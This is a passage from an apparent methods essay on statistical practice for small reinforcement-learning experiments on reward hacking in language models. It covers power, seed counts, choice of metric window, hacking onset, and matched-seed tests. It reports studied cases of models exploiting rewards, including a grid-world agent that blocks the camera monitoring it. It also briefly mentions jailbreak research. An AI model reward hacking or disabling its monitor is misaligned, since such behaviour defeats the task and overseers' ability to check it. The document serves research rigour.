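Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on RL for language models, uses a quick formula for the number of runs per arm needed for 80% power:

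n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ²/Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true effect. Verma measured a σ of about 5 points, which means 16 runs per arm for a 5-point effect, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. (One table caption in the book calls a 5-point gain defensible with three seeds, which contradicts this calculation.) Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs, but halving σ cuts it to a quarter. In one of Verma's comparisons, a compressed version of a model had about a third of the standard deviation of the full version, and the requirement fell from 56 runs to about seven.

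### Why significant results overstate the effect

Low power also distorts the effects that researchers do detect. Suppose an intervention truly lowers the hack rate by 10 points, and assume for simplicity that the standard deviation between runs is known to be 10 points. With three runs per arm, the standard error of the estimated effect is 10 × √(2/3), or 8.2 points. An estimate must therefore exceed 1.96 × 8.2, or 16 points, to be significant, so an accurate estimate of 10 points would fail the test.

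About 23% of such experiments would reach significance, and their estimates would average about 21 points, about twice the true effect of 10 points. The average significant estimate is about 17 points with five runs per arm and 13 with ten. A true effect of 10 points would therefore often produce a significant estimate like the 18.7-point reduction in the constructed data.

Estimates from small samples are inflated when people report or believe only the significant ones. Small samples alone do not cause this, because the estimates would average 10 points if researchers reported all of these experiments. Choosing one of several analyses because its result is significant inflates the estimate from a single experiment in a similar way.

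### Pooling runs across many tasks

Researchers who compare algorithms on benchmarks also often have only three to ten runs per task, but they test many tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined Atari 100k, a benchmark in which an algorithm learns each of 26 games from two to three hours of play. Most published results used three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained several well-known algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs to see how much a published score could have varied.

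The usual headline figure was the median of the 26 games' average scores. It varied so much that a reliable comparison would need 50 to 100 runs per game, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers considered enough. The paper recommends replacing it with the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. This takes into account the size of half the scores, which the median does not, and keeps a few extreme games from dominating the result as they can with an ordinary mean. On the James Bond game, for example, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level.

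They also recommend a confidence interval from a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs of each game separately. These intervals contained the true value about as often as they should with ten runs per game, but were too narrow with three. To show the spread of scores, which an average hides, they add a performance profile, a curve that gives the share of runs scoring above each threshold.

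Several published gains looked uncertain when analyzed this way. M-IQN's developers had presented it as better than Rainbow, an earlier algorithm, but the two algorithms' intervals on the full Atari benchmark overlapped heavily. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, UCB-DrAC had only a 40 to 50% probability of beating PLR on a randomly chosen game, although its developers had claimed an improvement. For many other claimed improvements, the probability of beating the older algorithm was 50 to 70%.

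A gain that is not statistically significant with few runs can still be real. In one Atari comparison, the difference between two algorithms was not significant with 5 to 15 runs per game but became significant with more. Agarwal and colleagues therefore prefer reporting intervals to labeling results significant or not significant.

These tools help less in a typical safety experiment, because three runs on one task give only three scores, compared with 78 from three runs on each of 26 games. For single Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and that even 30 were not quite enough for many games.

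Pooling results across tasks does not always make small samples reliable either. In *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran eight algorithms on 14 classic tasks, about 334,000 times per algorithm-task pair, which gave them a near-exact answer to test against. Bootstrap intervals for the combined scores needed between 10 and 100 runs per pair to be reliable, depending on how the tasks were weighted.

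### Rare bad runs

Trimming extreme scores also changes what the average measures. Suppose a team trains ten models with an intervention, and nine have a hack rate of 3% while the tenth has 85%. The mean is 11.2% and the interquartile mean is 3%. Someone studying typical behaviour might reasonably prefer the interquartile mean, but a developer who will train one model and release it needs to know that the intervention almost completely failed in one run out of ten.

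Patterson and colleagues make the same objection about ordinary RL. They saw rare, catastrophic failures of DQN, a standard algorithm, in nearly every environment they tested. In Cliff World, for example, a few agents learned to jump off the cliff every time. They argue that dropping those agents means ignoring the algorithm's shortcomings. They consider the interquartile mean most useful for collections of tasks in which some are trivial and others nearly impossible. Jordan and colleagues likewise say that anyone looking for reliable algorithms should use a measure that includes the worst results.

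A small experiment may contain no bad runs to trim. In another of Patterson and colleagues' examples, about 5% of DQN runs performed very badly. Ten runs would include none of these about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and three runs would include none 86% of the time. Without them, DQN would look better and more consistent than it is. For that task, Patterson and colleagues needed about 20 runs to capture the variation and 30 to estimate the average accurately.

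*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, to bound how often a new run would show an outcome. If none of 50 runs shows it, the true probability could still be as high as 7.1%. The same formula gives upper limits of 28% for ten runs, 43% for five and 56% for three, so three runs without a failure don't rule out an intervention that fails more than half the time.

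Safety researchers can adapt the performance profile by reporting the share of runs whose hack rate exceeds some limit, such as 50%. With only a few runs, they can show the hack rate of each one.

### Can a large effect show in a few runs?

Researchers can fairly reply that they do not have enough computing power for 20 runs per arm, and that a large, consistent effect is visible with fewer. Agarwal and colleagues used 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time for their Atari study. Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times the computation of typical published comparisons. They conclude that researchers should rely less on performance comparisons and do more small, controlled experiments on how a method works.

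Large effects can show in a few runs. In *Steering RL Training*, the average hack rate fell from about 79% to about 0% with three runs per arm. The permutation test would still give a p-value of 0.10 at best, but a test using a threshold set in advance could give a lower one. Suppose the researchers had defined a "hacking run" before training as one with a hack rate above 50%, and that all three baseline runs and none of the intervention runs met the definition. If the intervention did nothing and each run independently became a hacking run with probability q, the chance of this exact result would be q³(1 − q)³, which is never more than 1/64. Allowing for the opposite result doubles this to 1/32, or 0.031. The permutation test gives a higher figure because it treats the total of three hacking runs as fixed and counts only the ways they could be divided between the arms.

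This argument works only if the threshold is fixed in advance and the gap between the arms is wide enough for every run to fall clearly on one side of it. In the constructed data, a 50% threshold would put one of the three baseline runs with the intervention runs, but someone who had already seen the results could choose 46% and separate the arms perfectly.

Consistency is weaker evidence than size, because a few runs can agree by luck. If hack rates are normally distributed, the standard deviation measured from three runs will be less than half the true value about 22% of the time, and from five runs about 9% of the time. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, saw this in a benchmark where simulated robots must complete tasks while obeying safety limits. They ran eight methods on eight tasks with 20 seeds each. On average, the 95% confidence interval was ±40% of the mean with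 three seeds and ±22% with five. But on two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 did not, so the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, which nobody could have detected from the three-seed results alone.

Language model experiments show both patterns. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, three ways of filtering the training tests ranked in the same order of accuracy for all three seeds with the 7-billion-parameter model. In Mendi and Bent's experiment, the dependence gap under the simpler reward was positive for seeds 1 and 3 but negative for seed 2, so a team that had run only seeds 1 and 3 would have missed the negative result.

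A few intervention runs are therefore most convincing when the effect is several times larger than the spread between runs, and when researchers have estimated that spread from more than those few runs. Extra baseline runs are an efficient way to get that estimate, because a team can reuse them for every intervention it tests under the same settings. They also lower the smallest p-value an exact test can produce. With six baseline runs and three intervention runs, there are 84 ways to assign the labels, so a two-sided rank test can produce a p-value as low as 2/84, or 0.024. However, if the shared baseline runs happen to have unusually high hacking rates, every intervention will look better than it is.

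## How does the choice of metric window change the reported effect?

Statistical tests for small experiments take one number from each run, such as its hack rate. The hack rate changes during training, so researchers must first choose a metric window. The same runs can show a large effect in one window and none in another.

### An intervention that only delays hacking

Suppose a model never hacks until it discovers an exploit, and then hacks in every response until training ends at step 400. Three baseline runs discover the exploit at steps 120, 180 and 240. With the intervention, the runs discover it 80 steps later, at steps 200, 260 and 320, and nothing else changes.

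At step 250, all three baseline runs are hacking but only one intervention run is, so the average hack rate is 67 points lower with the intervention. Averaged over all 400 steps, the baseline runs hack 55% of the time and the intervention runs 35%, a reduction of 20 points. At step 400, every run is hacking and the reduction is zero. A team could report any of these figures without miscalculating.

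The 20-point figure also depends on when training stops. Each intervention run spends 80 fewer steps hacking, so once every run has started hacking, the average falls by 80 divided by the number of training steps. The reduction would be 10 points over 800 steps and 5 points over 1,600, although the delay would be the same.

A delay doesn't help developers who always train for 400 steps, since they still end up with a model that always hacks. But developers who watch for hacking and stop when it becomes common get 80 more steps of useful training. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, treat delay as a benefit for this reason. They built a simulator from the records of earlier RL runs and used it to look for orderings of programming problems that would delay hacking. In real training, four orderings chosen this way delayed hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four simpler orderings.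 Before hacking took over, the models' rate of correct solutions without hacking was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

### The windows in use

The table applies common windows to the delay example. The last row has no result because the example does not include task performance.

| Window | Question it answers | Effect of the 80-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | How much does the model hack after the planned training? | none |
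| Mean of the last 100 steps | How much does it hack towards the end? | 6.7 points lower |
| Area under the curve (average over the run) | How much hacking happens during training? | 20 points lower |
| Best checkpoint | How good is the best model that training produces? | depends on the meaning of "best" |
| Step of onset | When does hacking become common? | 80 steps later |
| Share of runs that ever pass a 50% hack rate | How often does training produce a hacking model? | none |
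| Checkpoints with equal task performance | How much does a model of a given ability hack? | not defined here |

The final checkpoint is the natural choice if developers will release that model, but a single checkpoint can be unusually good or bad. Averaging over the last part of training reduces this noise. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), which reviewed how researchers evaluated agents on Atari games, recommends such an average and suggests reporting it at several points in training. Its results give the average score over the last 100 games before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. In the delay example, results at steps 100, 250 and 400 would show gaps of 0, 67 and 0 points, so readers could see that the difference is temporary.

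The area under the curve uses all the measurements but not their order. Patterson and colleagues compare it to fitting a horizontal line through the learning curve, which hides both steady growth and sudden drops. On the Atari game Centipede, one algorithm in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* scored highly early on and then collapsed, while DQN scored lower but was more stable. The area under the curve made the unstable algorithm look much better. In one preregistered study, the area under the curve and final performance disagreed, so the choice between them can matter even when researchers plan ahead.

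Reporting the best checkpoint biases results upward. If researchers evaluate 20 checkpoints and report the highest score, that score is probably inflated by luck. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* therefore says that the chosen checkpoint needs a second, independent evaluation. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) rescored 24 arms from RL on language models under three rules for choosing which checkpoint to score. Letting each benchmark use its own best checkpoint raised average scores by 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new methods, compared with scoring every arm after the same amount of training. The largest leads remained under every rule, but several leads of less than a point did not. According to the paper, most publications in the area do not state which rule they used.

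Some researchers may make this choice without knowing it. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) found that the software library Stable Baselines3 returns the last model by default, while Sample Factory and RL Games choose the one with the best recent training scores. They trained agents on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each and found that such rules could select a model considerably worse than the best one in the run.

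In a reward hacking experiment, the "best" checkpoint is also ambiguous. The checkpoint with the highest training reward often hacks, because hacking earns reward, and the one with the lowest hack rate may be the untrained model. In the delay example, selecting for the highest reward gives a hack rate of 100% in both arms, and selecting for the lowest hack rate gives 0% in both. A sensible rule has to select for performance on the intended task, measured in a way that the model cannot exploit.

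The step of onset describes a delay most directly, but defining it requires a threshold. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. A noisy curve can cross the threshold briefly and fall back, so Patterson and colleagues suggest requiring several consecutive measurements past it. They use three, and admit that the number has no theoretical basis.

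Some runs may never reach the threshold. Deng and colleagues assign these runs the last training step, which makes a delay look shorter than it is. If training in the delay example had stopped at step 250, two intervention runs would not yet have started hacking. Assigning both an onset of 250 would give an average delay of 53 steps instead of 80. Researchers can avoid this distortion by reporting how many runs had not started hacking, or by using survival analysis, a set of methods for times known only to exceed some limit.

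Onset also varies a good deal between seeds. Deng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model ten times with each of eight training recipes and repeatedly split each set of ten runs into two groups of five. One group's median onset differed from the other's by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the most variable recipe. The 80-step delay in the example is 44% of the baseline's average onset, so with three runs per arm, a gap that large could easily come from differences between seeds.

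### Has the intervention worked, or has training not got far?

A model that has learned very little cannot hack much, with or without an intervention, so a low hack rate early in training is weak evidence of safety. Two recent studies illustrate this.

The first concerns MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a method meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. The agent learns to plan only a few steps ahead, so it has no incentive to prepare an exploit that brings reward later. An overseer that looks further ahead rates its actions, so the agent can still learn useful long-term behaviour. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid-world test environment, the agent can block the camera that monitors it and then score twice. In the original experiment, the hack rate after about a million training steps was 91.5% with ordinary RL and 0% with MONA. The MONA agent behaved as intended 99.9%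 of the time.

That result used an overseer with perfect information. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with simple classifiers that learned to judge actions from examples, and trained the agents for only 768 to 3,072 steps. The agents did not hack with any of the learned overseers, but even with the best one, the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time after 1,536 steps.

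Heath attributes this to too little training and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training could have produced a useful agent or brought the hacking back. The main comparison cannot show which would have happened, because its ordinary RL figure comes from the original long runs. The natural control would be ordinary RL trained for the same 1,536 steps. If that agent did not hack either, the short experiment could not show that the learned overseers prevented hacking. Heath also ran most settings with only one seed.

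The second study, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), tested a variation on inoculation prompting. The researchers first trained a language model on synthetic documents about a special mode, marked by an invented word, in which AI systems may misbehave. They then used RL to reward the model for giving dangerous advice while its instructions contained the word. Afterwards, they removed the word and checked whether the model still misbehaved.

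All RL runs lasted 2,000 steps, but runs of the same model that differed only in their seed could start misbehaving several hundred steps apart, and some never did. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the average curve therefore combines runs at different stages of the same change and may not resemble any one of them. With three of their document sets, the intervention slowed the spread of misbehaviour to ordinary contexts but did not prevent it, so all three could have counted as successes in a shorter experiment.

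O'Brien and colleagues also trained control models on documents with harmless content. In one set, the special mode made an AI relate every question to baking. In the experiments that rewarded both dangerous advice and following instructions, the baking model ended with a low rate of misbehaviour without the invented word because it had never become very misaligned. The documents had not confined the misbehaviour to the special mode, since the rate in each run was about the same with the word as without it. On a bar chart of final results, this would still look like a successful intervention, and the researchers warn that a low bar may mean "merely that RL had not got far".

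They could detect the problem because they could compare each model's behaviour with and without the word. If a model misbehaves often with the word and rarely without it, training has taught the behaviour and the intervention has contained it. If it rarely misbehaves either way, the experiment has not yet tested the intervention. Most interventions don't allow this comparison, but researchers can use performance on the intended task to check how far training has progressed.

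Khalifa and colleagues reported both hacking and performance on the real task in their number-game environment. Every intervention they tried kept hacking below 20%, so the interventions look similar on that measure. Only penalising hacks during RL and removing examples of hacking from the data used before RL also preserved performance on the real task. With the filtered data, hacking stayed near zero while the true reward rose to about 0.78. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) likewise reports hack rates alongside the share of programming problems that models solve honestly at the first attempt.

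Researchers can also compare checkpoints with equal task performance instead of equal numbers of steps. For example, they could measure each run's hack rate when it first solves 40% of test problems honestly. This shows whether an intervention reduces hacking or only slows all learning. However, researchers must then choose the threshold, and 30% could give a different answer from 40%.

Sometimes no matching checkpoints exist. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, one small model, Phi-4-mini, trained without an intervention, hacked in 99.9% of responses and solved only 1.2% of problems honestly. A baseline run like that may never reach the chosen level, and leaving it out would remove the runs in which hacking did the most damage. Plotting each run's hack rate against its task performance throughout training avoids both problems but does not give a single figure for the effect.

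### Choosing a window after seeing the results

In the constructed data, the average reduction across the first three seeds was 18.7 points over the last 100 steps. Over the whole run it was 4.0 points, since the baseline runs averaged (38 + 45 + 36)/3 = 39.7% and the intervention runs averaged (36 + 30 + 41)/3 = 35.7%.

| Seed | Reduction, last 100 steps | Reduction, whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 points | 2 points |
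| 2 | 9 points | 15 points |
| 3 | 26 points | −5 points |
| Average | 18.7 points | 4.0 points |

The effect is also no longer consistent across seeds, because over the whole run seed 3 hacked more with the intervention than without it. The standard t-test gives p = 0.047 for the late window and p = 0.39 for the whole run.

The two averages also give the hacking rate before the late window. Since the last 100 steps make up a quarter of the run, the average over the first 300 steps is (4 × whole run − last 100 steps)/3, or 32.9% for the baseline and 33.8% for the intervention. The arms hacked at about the same rate over the first 300 steps and then separated, whereas in the delay example the gap closes by the end. The intervention may have prevented a late rise in hacking, or the three baseline runs may have risen together by chance. Three seeds are too few to distinguish these explanations,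 and a team that reports only the late window leaves readers unaware of the question.

Choosing the more favourable window also raises the false-positive rate. Suppose a team decides to report a reduction if the hack rate is lower with the intervention for all three seeds. As with the sign test, an intervention that does nothing will meet this rule 12.5% of the time if the team fixes a single window in advance. Now suppose the team looks at four windows and reports whichever one meets the rule. If the windows were independent, the probability that at least one did so by chance would be

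1 − (1 − 0.125)⁴ = 41%.

Real windows overlap, or at least come from the same runs, so their results are correlated, which lowers the false-positive rate. With two independent windows, the rate would be 23%. If instead the differences between the arms are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8 between the two windows, both windows favour the intervention about 40% of the time for a given seed, and about 6% of the time for all three seeds. The chance that at least one window meets the rule is then 12.5 + 12.5 − 6.3, or about 19%. For four correlated windows, the rate is between 12.5%, the rate for a single window, and 41%, the rate for four independent ones.

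Picking the window with the largest reduction inflates the reported effect. With three runs per arm and a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, each window's estimate of the difference between arms has a standard error of 8.2 points. If an intervention does nothing and the team picks the largest reduction from four independent windows, it will report a reduction of 8.4 points on average.

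Researchers who record the brain's electrical response to a sight or sound have the same problem as those who analyse learning curves. They have to choose which milliseconds and which scalp electrodes to analyse. Luck and Gaspelin (2017), in *How to p-hack (and avoid p-hacking) in ERP Research*, call it "ridiculously easy" to find significant effects by letting the recorded data guide these choices.

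### Fixing a window without knowing the onset

There is a good argument for measuring only the phase of training in which hacking emerges. Before any run has discovered an exploit, there is no hacking to reduce, and once every run hacks constantly, differences in timing are no longer visible. An average over the whole run could therefore dilute a real effect with hundreds of uninformative steps. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports that most hacking behaviours emerged in the middle of training. This argument does not justify choosing the steps where the arms differ most.

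But nobody knows beforehand when that phase will occur. *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from brain recordings. The same team ran two experiments with very similar procedures, yet one response peaked about 200 milliseconds later in the second. A window copied from the first experiment would have missed it.

Their solution is to fix a rule for placing the window in advance, instead of fixing its time. The analyst averages the recordings from both conditions, without looking at the difference between them, and places the window on a feature of that pooled average, such as its peak. An RL team could preregister that it will average the hack-rate curves of all runs in both arms, find the first step at which the pooled rate reaches 50%, and compare the arms over the next 100 steps. In the delay example, half of the six runs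 are hacking by step 200, so the window runs from step 200 to 300. In that window, the hack rate averages 86.7% in the baseline arm and 46.7% in the intervention arm, a reduction of 40 percentage points.

Choosing the window from the pooled curve does not favour finding an effect, because the curve contains no information about which runs belong to which arm. In a permutation test, relabelling the runs leaves the pooled curve and the window unchanged, so the test compares the real labels with the alternatives over the same steps.

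The rule needs care when the arms have different numbers of runs. Let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of runs, N their total, and σ₁² and σ₂² the variances between runs at a given step. If each run counts equally in the pooled average, the covariance between that average and the gap between the arms is

(σ₁² − σ₂²)/N.

The covariance between the pooled average and the gap between arms is zero if the arms are equally variable, so a high pooled average does not make a gap in either direction more likely. If the analyst averages the two arm averages instead, the covariance is (σ₁²/N₁ − σ₂²/N₂)/2. With six baseline runs and three intervention runs, this is not zero even when the variances are equal. Bowman and colleagues showed with simulations and proofs that averaging the arm averages raises the false-positive rate, while counting every recording equally does not. In RL, however, one arm may vary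 much more than the other, and choosing the window from the pooled average can then introduce some bias even if every run counts equally.

A difference measured over a pooled window can also reflect a delay in hacking rather than a lasting reduction. The 40 points in the example fairly measure the difference while hacking is emerging, but a reader could mistake them for the effect on the finished model. Reporting the difference at the final checkpoint as well prevents this mistake.

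Another approach divides each run into phases according to its own curve. Echevarrieta and colleagues use a formula to mark where learning starts and where performance levels off. They chose one setting so that the phases looked right in their data, and say that it may need adjusting for other data. A team would have to fix that setting before seeing its results. Defining phases separately for each run can also remove the effect under study. In the delay example, a window that starts at each run's own onset gives a hack rate of 100% in both arms, however long the delay.

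Teams that do not want to choose a window can test the whole curve and correct for the number of comparisons. *The electrophysiology of language production* warns that testing several time windows separately raises the overall error rate, and recommends methods such as cluster-based tests. A common cluster-based test finds stretches of neighbouring time points where the conditions differ, then randomly reassigns the condition labels to estimate how often chance produces a stretch as strong. Such tests can find an effect at any time, but have lower power as a result. In some of Bowman and colleagues' simulations, a single window placed on the pooled average detected more real effects.

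The simplest option is to choose the window from a few pilot baseline runs. The main comparison must then use new baseline runs, since the pilot runs have already influenced the choice. The window should be wide, because five runs give only a rough idea of when hacking will start, as Deng and colleagues' data show. Whatever window a team chooses, it can publish the full hack-rate curve of every run with almost no extra work, so that others can check how much the result depends on the window.

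## When does matching seeds help, and when does it mislead?

Once each run has a single number, a team can compare the two arms' averages, or it can match seeds, which means giving both arms the same seeds and analysing the difference within each seed. In the constructed data, both methods give a reduction of 18.7 points over the first three seeds, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. The methods differ only in the uncertainty of that estimate. Matching reduces the uncertainty if seeds with a high hack rate in one arm also tend to have a high one in the other. Otherwise, with so few seeds, matching can make a real effect harder to detect.

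### What runs with the same seed have in common

Runs with the same seed usually share their prompt order and the random numbers used to sample their attempts, and sometimes the initial values of a LoRA adapter, as in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). Suppose a baseline run and an intervention run that penalises hacks start from the same weights with the same seed. On identical hardware and software, they can stay identical until the first hack. The penalty then changes one update, and from the next step on the runs learn from increasingly different attempts, even though they still share prompts and random numbers.

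Even a much smaller change can make two runs diverge. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a number game with 20 different seeds. The reward depended only on solving the problem. The trained models solved 34 to 49% of the test problems but admitted 26 to 90% of their failures.

Feng and colleagues then kept the seed fixed and changed only how the computer divided each training batch into smaller pieces, which affects nothing but rounding. The runs began with identical attempts and then diverged. Six ways of dividing the batch gave admission rates from 19 to 85%, about as wide a range as the 20 different seeds had given. Repeating a run with the same division reproduced it exactly all five times. Moving to another type of graphics processor changed the attempts from the first step, and the final admission rate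 was 20% on one type and 79% on the other.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found something similar in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and data order, and gave every copy the same safety training. They compared which jailbreaks, prompts meant to get past a model's refusals, worked on which models. The correlation across prompts was 0.844 for models pretrained separately from the same seed, 0.814 for models pretrained from different seeds, and 0.985 for models that shared a single pretraining run. Because these correlations are across prompts, not seeds, they don't directly measure how much matching would help, but they do show that models pretrained from the same seed can differ almost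 as much as models pretrained from different seeds.

### The variance of a paired difference

Let s₁ and s₀ be the standard deviations between runs in the intervention and baseline arms, and let r be the correlation between the arms across seeds. If r is 1, the results of the two arms rise and fall together perfectly. If r is 0, one arm's result for a seed does not help to predict the other's, at least not with a straight line. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance is r·s₁·s₀. For one seed, the difference between the arms therefore has variance s₁² + s₀² − 2r·s₁·s₀. Averaging over n independent seeds divides this by n:

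(s₁² + s₀² − 2r·s₁·s₀)/n.

If each arm has its own seeds, the last term disappears. Suppose each arm has three seeds and a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the effect is 8.2 points when r is 0, 5.8 when r is 0.5, and 2.6 when r is 0.9. If r is −0.5, it rises to 10 points. *FlowCred* (2026) applies the same identity within training to compare candidate outputs generated from the same random draws.

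Matching also helps less when one arm varies much more than the other. Even with perfect correlation, it can remove at most a share 2s₁s₀/(s₁² + s₀²) of the variance. A successful safety intervention may create this imbalance by leaving every run with nearly the same low hack rate. Feng and colleagues tested a penalty on drifting from the starting model in failed attempts. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 28 points to 9. With spreads that unequal, matching could remove at most 58% of the variance.

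Patterson and colleagues recommend paired comparisons because they can reach a sound conclusion with fewer runs. A seed that gives the agent a difficult starting position may hurt both algorithms without changing which one does better. They also recommend plotting one interval around the difference between the algorithms instead of a separate interval around each. In their comparison of DQN with another algorithm on Mountain Car, a simple driving task, the two learning curves look nearly the same early in training, and the difference is much easier to see in its own plot.

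### An economy where matching worked

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured r in a simulated economy where a government and 100 households learn by RL. In one arm, the government could also pay every household a basic income. Sharma trained both arms with the same 22 seeds under each of three government goals: high GDP, low inequality, and a mix of both. The correlations between the arms ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 for GDP and wealth inequality.

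The table shows the effect of the basic income under the mixed goal. Both intervals use the same 44 runs. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one household has everything).

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Paired 95% interval | Unpaired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth Gini | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income Gini | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
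| Taxes as a share of GDP | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |
| GDP per person (units of 100,000) | −0.9 | −3.1 to 1.3 | −23.1 to 21.2 |

For the first three outcomes, only the paired interval excludes zero, though for income inequality it barely excludes it. For GDP, both intervals include zero, but the paired one rules out large effects, while the unpaired one rules out very little.

Sharma suggests that the simulated economies settle into a small number of tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that the basic income makes a modest adjustment within it. In support of this, under the mixed goal the typical GDP difference between two economies with the same seed was only about 6% of the variation between seeds.

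A reward hacking experiment could behave the same way if the seed decided whether a run found the exploit and the intervention only affected what happened next. But Feng and colleagues found that rounding alone could redirect a run, so this is far from certain. Sharma studied only one simulator and one type of intervention, with no language model. Sharma also warns that matching seeds may help little where the seed does not control the main sources of randomness.

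### Correlations in language model training

Researchers rarely report r for language models, but some publish enough figures to calculate it. *The Illusion of Diversity* trained its new method and standard GRPO with the same three seeds. The gains for each seed and the standard deviations of the two arms imply an r of about 0.98 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.81 for the larger one. Matching seeds would help a lot in an experiment like that.

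Three pairs of runs are far too few to estimate r, however. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, the same six runs give a correlation across seeds between the two methods' scores of about −1.0 when the models get one attempt per problem, and +0.97 when they get 256. If two arms' scores were independent and normally distributed, three pairs would give a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time.

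Feng and colleagues ran 20 pairs, so their experiments give better estimates. Their reported intervals for the share of problems solved imply an r of about 0.6 between two versions of the drift penalty, but only about 0.1 or lower between the penalty and no penalty. This is plausible, since runs under similar rules should take longer to diverge. Both estimates are still very uncertain, with ranges of roughly 0.2 to 0.8 for the first and −0.4 to 0.5 for the second.

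All of these figures concern task success, and none gives r for a hack rate. Behaviour that the reward does not directly constrain may well be less consistent.

The differences from a few pairs can also agree by luck. Feng and colleagues tried shielding a model's admission of failure from the penalty that training applies to the failed attempt. In a pilot with three matched pairs, this raised the admission rate by 19 points, with an interval from 2 to 37. Two new experiments on the same task, with 15 and 20 pairs, found increases of about 5 points that were not statistically significant. If the reported intervals are ordinary t-intervals, the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 7 points in the pilot but 30 and 22 points in the larger experiments. The pilot's interval excluded zero partly because its three differences happened to be close together.

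### Does pairing cost anything when the correlation is zero?

Sharma writes that with zero correlation, paired evaluation reduces to ordinary unpaired evaluation "without loss of efficiency". This is true of the variance of the estimate, since the term containing the correlation r vanishes, but not of the interval or the test, because researchers have to estimate the variance from the same few runs.

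The critical value of t depends on the test's degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information about the spread. An unpaired test on n runs per arm has 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom, while a paired test has n − 1 because it uses only the n differences. With three seeds, pairing raises the critical value from 2.78 to 4.30, which makes the interval 55% wider if r is zero.

Pairing has to remove enough variance to offset its larger critical value. If both arms are equally variable, the paired interval is narrower only when r, the correlation between the arms across matched seeds, exceeds 1 − (t₁/t₂)², where t₁ is the unpaired critical value and t₂ the paired one.

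| Seeds per arm | Critical t, unpaired | Critical t, paired | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.78 | 4.30 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.78 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 0.14 |
| 22 | 2.02 | 2.08 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 0.04 |

Pairing loses almost no statistical power with Sharma's 22 seeds or with the 30 runs per algorithm in one of Patterson and colleagues' examples, so their advice is sound for experiments of that size. With three seeds, the loss can be substantial. Suppose an intervention truly lowers the hack rate by 20 points and both arms have a standard deviation of 10. An equal-variance t-test on separate seeds would detect the effect 46% of the time. A paired test would detect it only 29% of the time if the correlation between paired results, r, were zero, but 95% of the time if r were 0.9. A team with three seeds usually doesn't know r, or therefore whether pairing would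 raise or lower its power.

### Three tests on the same six runs

In the last 100 steps, the reductions for the first three seeds of the constructed data were 21, 9 and 26 points. The table adds a paired test to the two unpaired t-tests.

| Test | p-value | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, equal variances | 0.047 | 0.4 to 37.0 points |
| Paired | 0.066 | −3.0 to 40.4 points |
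| Unpaired, Welch | about 0.09 | about −7 to 45 points |

The correlation across these three seeds is 0.96, well above the break-even value of 0.58, yet the paired interval is wider than the equal-variance one because the baseline runs vary much more than the intervention runs. Matching removes 41% of the variance, and a perfect correlation would have removed only 43%. The high correlation was also a fluke of the first three seeds, since the correlation across all six seeds in the data set is −0.21.

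A team that ran a paired test, an equal-variance t-test and Welch's test could justify reporting whichever it preferred. It could argue for the paired test because the seeds match, for an unpaired test because the correlation is unknown, and for the equal-variance version because many researchers use it by default. Suppose the intervention does nothing, the arms are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the team reports a result if either the paired or the equal-variance test is significant. With three seeds, its false-positive rate is 7.9% instead of 5%. Also running Welch's test does not raise the rate further, because with equal numbers of runs it has the same t as the equal-variance test and never more degrees of freedom.

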